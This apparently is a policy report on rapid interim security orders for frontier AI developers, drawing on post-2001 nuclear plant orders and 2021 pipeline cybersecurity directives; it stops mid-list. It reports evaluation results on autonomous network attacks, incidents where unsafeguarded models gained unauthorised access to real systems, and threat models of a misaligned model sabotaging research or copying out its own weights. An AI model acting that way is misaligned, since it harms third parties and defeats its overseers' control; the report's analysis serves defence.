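# Rapid interim security requirements for frontier AI developers when threat assessments change

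## Interim security requirements and what they protect

An interim security requirement is a binding security measure that a public authority imposes quickly and for a limited time, after which it lapses, is renewed or is replaced by a permanent rule. Authorities in several countries have imposed such requirements on nuclear plants, pipelines, telecoms networks and government computers. Their use is recent and mostly untested for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability.

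One argument for interim security requirements is that threat assessments can change faster than regulations. A threat assessment is an authority's judgement of who might attack or what might go wrong, by what means and how soon. It can change in a day if an intelligence service learns of a planned operation or testers find that a new AI model can do something no earlier model could. A US federal regulation commonly takes a year or more to make.

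One such change came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. No model had finished it before. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

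The simulated network had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that a real company would run, and nothing penalised the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a foothold in them. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was built around industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the April score of 3 in 10. If a regulator had begun drafting a rule around the April results, those results would have been out of date within weeks. A rule that listed models by name would have missed the change because the newer version kept the same name.

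### What there is to protect

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, come first on most lists of what to protect. RAND, a US research organisation, explained why in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, escapes the developer's monitoring, and can remove safeguards trained into the model. But frontier weights fill terabytes, so defenders can notice or block an outgoing copy more easily than a stolen document.

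It is hard to say how often model weights have been stolen. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND had already counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but the leaks came from people with legitimate copies, not from break-ins. At least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the true number higher because sophisticated attacks are hard to defend against. RAND has since extended its framework to research know-how, which it considers far harder to contain than weights because it is in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A requirement to secure only the weights would therefore do little to protect this know-how.

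Training and evaluation systems need protection against tampering as much as against copying. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the AI companies, counts a model's inputs among the assets to protect, since an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor in it. In evaluation systems, developers and testers deliberately switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do at its worst, so the least restrained version of a model may be running in a hastily built test environment.

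Dangerous findings that the developer has not released also need protection. If a model can discover software vulnerabilities by itself, as AISI observed of Mythos Preview, its developer may have a list of unpatched flaws in other people's products. Records of biological testing could show an attacker which lines of questioning worked. Such findings are small enough to email, so limits on bulk data transfer, which work well for weights, would not protect them.

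The last item lies outside the company. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside contractor's test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case that AISI disclosed on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, where testers had deliberately given it internet access. In all of these incidents, the exposed parties were strangers whose systems the model could reach, and nothing was stolen from the developer.

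### Outsiders, insiders and the models themselves

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, using a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device, bribery, and military takeover. Writing an order is difficult in practice because strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a company with excellent network security loses the benefit of it if a second copy of the weights is carelessly protected.

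Insiders have legitimate access, so many defences against outsiders do not stop them. RAND's interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a company's internal models increase the damage a malicious insider can do.

The boundary between insider and outsider is also blurry. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models beyond their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks, included Mythos Preview for about two of them, and lacked the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic contained the incident within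 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors took no weights, and did not need them to use the models without those filters.

A model can also be the source of the threat. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider because it may sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. They argue that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such a model, though their draft contains no measures specific to it. The overlap is plausible for theft, because a physical cap on outgoing data stops a spy, a disgruntled engineer or a model. It is weaker for the July and August incidents, because an agent with internet access can attack a third party without moving any large file. A developer could therefore pass a strict inspection of its weight storage and still fail to prevent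 such an attack.

Developers differ on how much of this requires new measures. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI" (*Frontier Safety Roadmap*). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats background checks and access restrictions as enough for now to address one part of the problem, employees who misuse a model's dangerous capabilities.

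### Security levels and current practice

Most of this debate uses the SL1 to SL5 scale from the 2024 RAND study. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined each security level by the class of attacker it would probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe that last class as the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

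Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it and adds redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

Two features of the scale matter to anyone writing it into a legal instrument. RAND attached a list of measures to each level but said that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google accordingly adopts the goals of the levels and leaves the measures open. An order to "reach SL4" would therefore give an auditor very little to check. The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

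No developer's actual security level is publicly known. A lead of the SL5 Task Force said this in a presentation, *Security*, and mentioned that researchers' own laptops sometimes still held weights. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is only an outsider's estimate. Anthropic describes its models as highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attempts.

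Google's framework of April 2026 recommends "Security level 2+", which is SL2 plus protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 once models substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 once they can replace whole research teams. An earlier version recommended only SL2 for dangerous misuse. Nevo, who led the RAND study, objected in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that this would stop neither crime syndicates nor insiders. SL2+ answers much of his objection, but it deliberately excludes protection against states. Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but it judges higher security unwarranted because automated defence may reduce the harm and stricter measures slow innovation. It also allows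 itself to accept a lower level if that matches what others apply to similar models, so if several companies do the same, the least careful one sets the level for the rest.

According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's recommendation for the industry as a whole is more demanding and names SL4, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own progress shows that such protection is slow to build. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that networks cut off from the internet would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in them soon, though without matching physical security. Its target for a broad upgrade of its defences is July 2027. It considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams some months before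 then, "as soon as early 2027".

The SL5 Task Force is planning even further ahead. It aims to have the groundwork ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* considers this too late on the default path, because it expects AI research to be automated first. Shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot retrofit them at short notice. An order with a deadline in days or weeks therefore cannot bring a developer to a higher security level, but it can secure compensatory measures, which are temporary safeguards that cover a known gap until a lasting fix is in place. The worked example near the end covers which of these measures are quick enough.

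### Five instruments, from advice to emergency rule

Companies could in principle do all this unprompted, but they tend to stop short. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that each further layer of protection costs the company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Governments also hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers cannot see, so they are often the first to learn that the threat has changed, but developers control the machines. Governments have five main instruments for closing that gap. The times in the table assume that the authority already has the legal power it needs.

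| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it acts | How long it lasts | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory: an official warning with recommended measures | Nobody | Hours | Until the authority withdraws it | Usually no route to court, as it creates no duty |
| Negotiated commitment: measures that a company promises a government | The companies that sign | Days to months, as talks allow | As long as the text provides, or the company's goodwill holds | Decline to sign, or withdraw |
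| Order: a binding instruction to named companies or licence holders | The addressees | Hours to days | Until it expires or the authority lifts it | A hearing before the authority, then court; the duty often continues meanwhile |
| Directive: a binding instruction to a class of operators or agencies under a standing statutory power | Every member of the class | Days | Often a fixed term, with renewal | Companies can go to court; government agencies mostly argue inside government |
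| Emergency rule: a regulation that takes effect before the normal public consultation | Everyone who fits its description, newcomers included | Days to weeks | Until it expires, a permanent rule replaces it, or a court strikes it down | Court, over the missing consultation as well as the content |

An advisory has more effect than its legal status suggests, because a company that ignores one and is then breached will have to explain itself to customers and insurers. A negotiated commitment can go further than any existing statute. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, for example, 16 large AI companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The consequences for a signatory that falls short depend on the text of the commitment, and are often limited to bad publicity.

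The step from commitment to order matters most in law, because from that point on a developer that refuses can be penalized. US law treats an order to a named company as a decision in an individual case, so the authority need not consult the public first. It must still give the company a fair chance to contest the order, though sometimes only afterwards. The authority can also issue the order confidentially and include technical detail that attackers should not see. However, an order binds only the company it names. If three developers run comparable models and only one receives an order, that developer alone bears the cost of complying, and attackers can target the other two. Directives and emergency rules remove this unfairness by covering the whole class of developers, but someone must define that class in advance or defend the definition in court.

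### The good-cause exception

Legal disputes over emergency rules in the United States are usually about consultation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider public comments. The final rule generally cannot take effect until at least thirty days after it is published. An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it must state the finding and its reasons in the rule. A similar clause lets it waive the thirty-day wait.

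Consultation is unnecessary for minor changes in which the public has little interest. It is impracticable when the delay would keep the agency from doing its job, such as averting an imminent hazard. It is contrary to the public interest when announcing a rule in advance would defeat its purpose, which could clearly happen if an agency proposed closing a security hole months before anyone had to close it. In an AI security emergency, an agency would rely on one of the last two grounds.

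Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly because almost any agency can claim urgency, and a broad reading would leave little of the duty to consult. Comments are also most useful before an agency has committed itself. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an emergency rule that let makers of non-compliant diesel engines pay a penalty and keep selling them, because the urgency was essentially one manufacturer's commercial trouble. Two years later, in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC*, the same court refused to defer to the agency on whether good cause existed. The FCC had warned that a fund for telephone captioning might run out of money, but the court found too little evidence of when, or whether, it would. Agencies also lose when they have caused the urgency by waiting.

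Security cases have gone better for the government. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld rules that revoked pilots' licences if the Transportation Security Administration judged them a threat. The government had issued the rules without prior public comment after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Good cause lets an agency skip procedural steps, but it doesn't give the agency powers that Congress never granted. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's emergency standard on Covid vaccination and testing, about ten weeks after its publication, because it thought the agency had probably exceeded its statutory authority.

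To act on AISI's April 2026 results, an agency would have needed a statute that covers AI developers' security and a record showing imminent harm. Three successes in ten attempts on a network without defenders are evidence of a new capability, but a developer's lawyers would have asked what they prove about defended networks, and AISI had said it could not tell. The May results would have strengthened the record, but the agency would also have faced the question of why it had waited.

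## Orders to US nuclear plants after 11 September 2001

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it advised the plants to tighten their security. It then ordered them to do so, sent inspectors, and finally wrote the requirements into permanent rules, the last major one in March 2009.

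### From advisories to an order

On the day of the attacks, the Commission advised every nuclear plant to go to its highest level of security. It issued more advisories over the following months as new intelligence came in, and began a full review of its security requirements. The advisories were not binding, but the plants acted on them, and in February 2002 the Commission still judged their responses adequate to protect the public.

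The NRC nevertheless issued a binding order, EA-02-026, on 25 February 2002, because the high threat had lasted longer than expected and it wanted a consistent level of protection across the industry (NRC, 2002). Collins acknowledged in the covering letter to the plants' chief nuclear officers, *Issuance of Order for Interim Safeguards and Security Compensatory Measures*, that they had already acted "voluntarily and responsibly". But a company that hired extra guards on advice could let them go when money was short, whereas under the order it would need the Commission's permission.

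The order required all 104 commercial plants to take interim compensatory measures. The plants had already taken some of these under the advisories, and others resulted from the Commission's review. The exact list is secret, and CNN's *NRC upgrades security at U.S. nuclear* (2002) gives only general categories, including more patrols, stronger guard forces and additional security posts.

The order took effect immediately, so plants had a legal duty to start work at once, but they had until 31 August 2002, about six months later, to finish. The order came more than five months after the attacks, which put the deadline almost a year after them. The Commission had even announced the orders in advance, in a press release on 14 February (NRC, 2002). The earlier advisories had therefore covered the urgent security measures, and the order made those measures lasting requirements.

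### How the order bound the plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a licence to operate a commercial reactor in the United States. It allows the Commission to set safety and security standards by order as well as by regulation, and to modify existing licences. The Commission used both powers in EA-02-026, which made the secret list of measures a condition of every operating reactor's licence. An operator that ignored the list would be breaching its licence, and the Commission could fine it or, in a serious case, shut the plant down.

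Under 10 CFR 2.202, the Commission regulation that governs such orders, licensees normally get a chance to contest an order before it takes effect. The Commission can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it. In EA-02-026, it made that finding in a single sentence.

Each licensee then had 20 days to send the Commission a schedule for every measure. In that time it also had to tell the Commission, with reasons, if it could not comply with a measure, its site did not need the measure, or the measure would breach another regulation or its licence. It also had to report once all the measures were in place.

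The order also dealt with measures that might make a reactor less safe to operate. For example, a locked door that keeps out an attacker can delay an operator trying to reach a valve. A licensee that saw such a conflict had to explain it within 20 days and propose either another way of achieving the same objective or a schedule for altering the plant. If neither would work, it had to list the measure as one it could not carry out. One official, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, could relax any condition in writing if the licensee showed good reason. The Commission could therefore send the same list of measures to 104 plants without knowing in advance where it would cause problems.

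Licensees had the right to a hearing, but only after the order took effect. Each licensee had to answer the order within 20 days, either consenting or objecting under oath and giving its factual and legal reasons. Licensees and anyone else harmed by the order could also request a hearing on whether it should stand. If nobody did, the order became final after the 20 days.

A request for a hearing did not suspend the order. To get relief in the meantime, a licensee had to show that the order, including its immediate effect, rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. This would be hard for a licensee to show if the evidence was intelligence it had not seen.

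People who thought the measures were too weak had nothing to gain from the hearing, because it could only decide whether the order should stand. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), a federal appeals court had upheld the NRC's refusal to admit such people. Going straight to court was no easier. The environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC for more protection at Indian Point, a plant near New York City, and sued when the NRC refused. The NRC moved to dismiss the case, citing the security orders as evidence that it had not neglected its duty and arguing that courts could not review its refusal. The appeals court in New York dismissed the suit in 2004.

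Only people with authorised access could read the list of measures the plants had to take. The Commission designated it as safeguards information, a category of unclassified but sensitive detail about nuclear security that the Atomic Energy Act protects from disclosure. The Commission published the order's reasons, deadlines and hearing rights in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

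### The 2003 orders and the design basis threat

The Commission issued four more orders to reactor operators in 2003. The first, on 7 January, tightened the vetting of people with access to critical parts of a plant. The other three, on 29 April, covered guards' working hours, guards' training, and the design basis threat, which is the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. The training order, which is mostly secret, required more frequent firearms practice and more exercises. The table shows the timetables of the other orders alongside the 2002 timetable.

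| Order | Subject | Answer due | Measures due | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-02-026, 25 February 2002 | Interim compensatory measures | 20 days | 31 August 2002 | Secret |
| EA-02-261, 7 January 2003 | Access and vetting | 20 days | Most by 7 July 2003, one by 7 April 2003, two by 7 January 2004 | Secret |
| EA-03-038, 29 April 2003 | Guards' working hours | 35 days | 29 October 2003 | Public |
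| EA-03-086, 29 April 2003 | Design basis threat | 35 days | New plans by 29 April 2004, in operation by 29 October 2004 | Secret |

The NRC's access order, *In the Matter of all Operating Power Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses* (2003), set three deadlines so that the slowest measure would not delay the quickest. The later orders gave licensees longer to answer, which suggests that the Commission considered the matter somewhat less urgent by then.

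Guards had been working much longer hours since the attacks, partly because of the heightened security, and tired guards are less alert. To address this, NRC's *All Operating Power Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)* (2003) limited each guard to 16 hours' work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and required a break of at least 10 hours between shifts. It also limited the average for the whole guard force to 48 hours a week, or 60 during planned shutdowns.

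When the threat level rose, a plant could exceed the limit on guards' average hours for up to 120 days, but it had to start cutting hours after 90 days. Each further rise in the threat level restarted the count. The limits on individual guards' hours still applied, with documented exceptions. An interim requirement that depends on people working longer will usually need similar limits, because staff become less effective as an emergency continues.

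The design basis threat had a wider effect because a plant's defences depend on it. A regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, already described the threat in general terms, including truck bombs, which the Commission had added in 1994. The order in the Federal Register (2003) replaced this description with a tougher, secret one. Every plant had to revise its physical security, contingency and guard training plans to meet the new threat and get the Commission's approval for them. A plant could depart from the standard defences if it showed that its alternatives protected it equally well.

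RAND's security levels also describe an attacker and leave the choice of defences open. The nuclear version adds a regulator-approved plan. Even if inspectors cannot easily judge whether a site would defeat the attack, they can at least check whether it has followed its plan.

The 2002 measures served as interim security while this work went on. The NRC told Representative Nita Lowey that they provided adequate security in the current threat environment while it reviewed the design basis threat. Once a plant's new plans were approved and fully in operation, the Commission would consider requests to relax the 2002 order.

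The Commission set the new standard at the "largest reasonable threat" that, in its view, current law could expect a private company's guards to defeat (NRC, 2003). It first consulted people in federal agencies, state governments and the industry who held security clearances. In January 2003, for instance, it invited reactor operators and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, to a meeting on the revisions, which only people with clearances could attend (NRC, 2003).

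Representative Edward Markey had already questioned the Commission about meeting notes that mentioned "considerable pressure" over the design basis threat. Meserve (2003), then the Commission's chairman, replied that the notes did not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Commission staff had removed some weapons from the draft threat after industry objections. GAO found that this gave the appearance that the changes reflected what the industry considered feasible to defend against and not only what terrorists might do. An authority that sets requirements for AI developers would face the same difficulty because it would also need the companies' technical knowledge to know what is possible.

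### What inspectors checked

In August 2002, shortly before the deadline, the Commission issued instructions for auditing the interim measures. Inspectors completed the first phase at every plant by the end of that year and were to finish the rest in 2003. The detailed results were secret because the measures were, so most of the public evidence about the quality of the Commission's inspections comes from GAO.

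In 2003, GAO criticized the annual security inspections, which were separate from the audits of the orders. It found that inspectors often classed problems as "non-cited violations", which required neither a written response from the plant nor a follow-up check. At one plant, guards had let several people in without searching them by hand after detectors picked up metal in their clothing. GAO warned that classing problems as non-cited violations could make plants look more secure than they were.

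In 2004 GAO told Congress that the Commission was reviewing the plants' new security plans largely on paper rather than by visiting the plants, and would need about three years to test them all in force-on-force exercises (mock attacks). A plant could therefore meet its deadline and have an approved plan well before anyone knew whether the plan worked.

### The objection that the orders were really rules

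Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian anti-nuclear group, challenged the design basis threat orders in the federal appeals court in Washington on 30 June 2003. They objected that the Commission had changed a regulation without public comment, but they did not want the court to lift the tougher standard. Five days earlier, Nelson (2003), in *Orders Revising Design Basis Threat, Nos. EA-03-086 and EA-03-087*, had offered a compromise under which the Commission could keep the new standard as an interim measure if it began a proper rulemaking for any permanent change. Public Citizen's *Groups Challenge Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Attempt to Issue Rules by Fiat* (2003) repeats that position.

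The Commission first tried to have the case dismissed. By law, only a "party aggrieved" by such an order can challenge it in court. *Reply to Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (Heck, 2003) argued for the Commission that the groups could have become parties by asking for a hearing. The groups answered that the Commission would have turned them away under *Bellotti*. The court left this question to the judges who would hear the whole case (Cordes, 2003, *Litigation Report*).

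On the main question, the groups relied on the Commission's own wording. The order stated that the new threat superseded the one in the regulation, and the Commission's lawyers conceded that an agency cannot amend a regulation without notice and comment. The lawyers called the wording "inartful" and argued that the order had only added detail. In *Petitioners' Reply Brief*, Nelson and Frost (2004) replied that a court must judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later.

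They also denied that the Commission had decided individual cases. It had reviewed its policy and announced a new standard for all plants, which is normally done by rule, without examining whether any particular plant was secure enough. The Commission could not rely on the good-cause exception because it had made no finding of good cause. The same court had held in 1983 that the Atomic Energy Act imposes its own duty to consult, with no such exception. If the order was a rule, it was unlawful, however urgent the threat.

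The Commission set out its reply most fully in another dispute. In July 2004 it had ordered four licensees to tighten security for shipments of spent nuclear fuel, and Public Citizen had asked for a hearing on the same grounds. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2005), the NRC assumed for the sake of argument that the group was entitled to raise the point, then rejected it. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allows the Commission to set standards by order, so an order can create duties for the future. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, modifying a licence is adjudication, which requires no public comment. The 2004 order bound only the four companies it named, would not apply to future licensees, and lasted only until the Commission decided otherwise.

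The Commission also gave practical reasons. It already had procedures for protecting secret information in individual cases, it could adjust the requirements for each licensee, and it could change them more quickly as the threat changed.

These arguments fit the fuel shipment order better than the design basis threat order. Four companies with shipments planned soon look like individual cases, while all the operating reactors together look like a class. The shipment order also added to the regulations, whereas the design basis threat order was written to replace part of one. The February 2002 order fell in between because it covered all the reactors but only supplemented the regulations.

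Nelson and Frost had also answered the practical points, noting that the Commission had consulted the public on truck bombs while keeping some details secret, so secrecy need not rule out consultation. Companies could also seek exemptions from a rule, just as they could seek changes to an order. The Commission's best practical argument was speed, because changing a rule would have meant consulting again each time the threat changed.

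The court never ruled on these arguments, which left open whether the orders had been lawful. Shortly before the hearing on 10 September 2004, the Commission told the court that it intended to write a rule after all. A week after the hearing, the court put the case on hold to let it do so, according to Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups’ Court Case Forces Nuclear Regulatory Commission to Conduct Public* (2004). The D.C. Circuit (2005) extended the pause in January and told the parties to come back once the rulemaking had begun, or by 30 June at the latest. The orders stayed in force during the pause, and the plants still had to meet the new threat by 29 October 2004.

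### From interim orders to permanent rules

NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed to turn the April 2003 design basis threat requirements into a general regulation, and the NRC published the final rule on 19 March 2007. Public Citizen and its allies challenged this rule too, this time over its content. They argued that the Commission had not explained how it decided what a private guard force could reasonably defend against. Public Citizen also argued that this limit unlawfully let cost restrict how well the plants protected the public. In 2009 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the rule.

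The NRC issued a broader rule in March 2009. It had based most of the proposed version on four of the five orders: the 2002 interim measures and the orders on access, training and the design basis threat. The fifth order's limits on guards' hours went into a separate 2008 rule on fitness for duty. Plants had until 31 March 2010, eight years after the first order, to comply with most of the 2009 rule.

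Some of the interim measures lasted even longer. TMIA's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Station, Unit 1* records that the Commission withdrew measure B.1.a of the 2002 order for that reactor. The number of the withdrawal document dates it to about January 2021, after the reactor had closed in 2019.

None of the orders had an expiry date. The 2002 order was to last until the Commission announced a significant change in the threat or completed its review, and the 2003 orders until it "determines otherwise". The Commission therefore never had to justify renewing them, and it did not promise to write a rule on the design basis threat until the groups had sued. An expiry date would have forced the Commission to decide sooner, but could also have left plants without binding requirements if the rulemaking ran late.

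The delay let the Commission learn from several years of practice before it settled the rules. But by the time the public could comment, the plants had already hired the guards and rebuilt their defences around the secret threat, so comments were less likely to change anything fundamental.

The Commission has since used the same mechanism for other orders. NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)* was another security order that cited the 2001 attacks. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) required plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they were designed to withstand.

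### What depends on licensing

Frontier AI developers in the United States do not need a federal licence to train or run a model, so there is no licence for an agency to modify. Congress could still give an agency the power to issue security orders without creating licences. The agency would need to enforce those orders by other means, such as fines or court injunctions, because it could not threaten to revoke a licence.

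It would also lose the part of the Commission's legal argument that rested on modifying licences. The Commission's argument was open to challenge even with licences, and an order to every frontier AI developer would be easier to challenge as a rule presented as an order, unless the statute clearly authorised it.

Licensing had also given the Commission a complete list of the companies it needed to reach. The 2002 order came with an attachment naming each plant, its licence number and a responsible executive. The plants already had security plans that the Commission could order them to revise, inspectors who knew the sites, and staff who knew how to handle safeguards information. An AI authority without such arrangements would have to find out, mostly before an emergency, which companies train frontier models, where they keep the weights, and who at each company may read a secret order.

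The advisories also depended on licensing, though less obviously. Plant operators who followed them in September 2001 knew that the Commission could order the same measures at any time. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would respond as well to advisories from an agency that could not issue orders.

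## Emergency directives to US pipelines, and the failed water-system memorandum

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for the security of US pipelines. It does not license pipelines, so it could not add conditions to a licence as the nuclear regulator had done. Instead, in May 2021, it used an emergency power dating from 2001 to impose new cybersecurity duties on about a hundred pipeline operators within three weeks of an attack. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had no comparable power, issued a memorandum that tried to impose cybersecurity checks on water systems, and withdrew it after seven months.

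### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the north-eastern states, found ransomware on its business computers. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline as a precaution and kept it closed for about a week.

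TSA already had voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), it did not track who followed them. It also had few people to do so. GAO reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014 before growing again.

### A power written for emergencies

TSA acted under section 114(l)(2) of title 49 of the United States Code. If TSA's Administrator determines that TSA must issue a regulation or security directive immediately to protect transportation security, the Administrator "shall issue" it without notice, public comment or the prior approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes TSA. The clause overrides any conflicting law or executive order, including orders that require a cost-benefit analysis. According to TSA's internal procedures, it can use the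 power on any company in the transportation sector.

An agency that relies on the good-cause exception has to convince a court that the situation was urgent, but section 114(l)(2) lets TSA decide that for itself.

In exchange, Congress limited how long TSA could act alone. A directive lasts at most 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. Its members come from the Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation, Justice, Defense and the Treasury, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Security Council. The Board ratified the May 2021 directive on 3 July, 36 days after the directive took effect, and ratified its successor on 17 August, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) and a later DHS notice with the same title.

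The Board can stop a directive that other departments think unwise, but it is a check inside the executive branch. The deputy secretary of Homeland Security, or whoever is doing that job, chairs the Board, so TSA's parent department leads the review of TSA's work.

### The first directive

TSA announced its first pipeline directive on 27 May 2021, and it took effect at 12:01 the next morning. It covered operators TSA had already notified that their pipelines or liquefied natural gas facilities were critical. TSA could identify them quickly because a 2007 law had required it to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and inspect their critical facilities. That law had given TSA something like the list the nuclear regulator got from licensing.

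TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) imposed three duties, each with its own deadline. Operators had seven days to name a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate, whom the government could reach at any hour. The coordinator had to be a US citizen eligible for a security clearance, presumably so that officials could share intelligence with them.

From the first day, operators also had to report cybersecurity incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, within 12 hours of identifying them. The broad definition of an incident included malicious software found on any system, physical attacks on network equipment, and events whose cause was still under investigation. An operator that lacked some details had to report what it had and add the rest later.

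The third duty was a gap assessment, due within 30 days. Each operator compared its practices with the cybersecurity section of TSA's voluntary guidelines, using a form that TSA supplied, and reported every gap with a plan and timeline for closing it. The blank form was public, but once an operator answered any question on it, the form became sensitive security information, which federal rules protect from disclosure.

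Operators could send comments, and TSA could amend the directive in response, but comments did not delay the directive. An operator that could not carry out a measure had to tell TSA immediately and could propose an alternative for approval.

These duties gave the government information and a person to call, but none of them would have closed the account the attackers used to enter Colonial's network. They probably took effect so quickly because a company can name a coordinator in a week without changing its computer systems.

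### Prescribed measures and control systems

On 20 July 2021, TSA announced a second directive, which added technical measures. According to TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021), owners and operators of critical pipelines had to put in place several "urgently needed" protections. They had to take specific steps against ransomware and other known threats, prepare an attack recovery plan, and have their network design reviewed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Urgently needed cybersecurity measures ordered for pipelines* noted that TSA did not release the text. This kept the details from attackers, but it also prevented outside engineers from pointing out mistakes.

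Pipeline companies and their trade associations soon complained that the measures suited office computers better than industrial control systems. These systems open valves, run pumps and monitor pressure, and many operate for years without a restart. Installing a security patch may mean stopping the flow of fuel, and the equipment's maker may first need to test the patch. Some controllers cannot support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords could keep a control-room operator out during an emergency.

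TSA could approve alternatives, as it had under the May directive, but it had to handle each exception separately. The nuclear regulator had used a similar procedure with inspectors who knew the plants, whereas TSA was still building its pipeline expertise while it judged the requests.

### From measures to outcomes

TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022. In place of detailed measures, the new version, known as 02C, set outcomes that every operator had to achieve and let each one propose how. Operators first had to identify their critical cyber systems, meaning those whose compromise could disrupt operations. They then had to meet four goals:

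- Separate office networks from control networks, so that the pipeline can keep running if an attacker gets into the office side.
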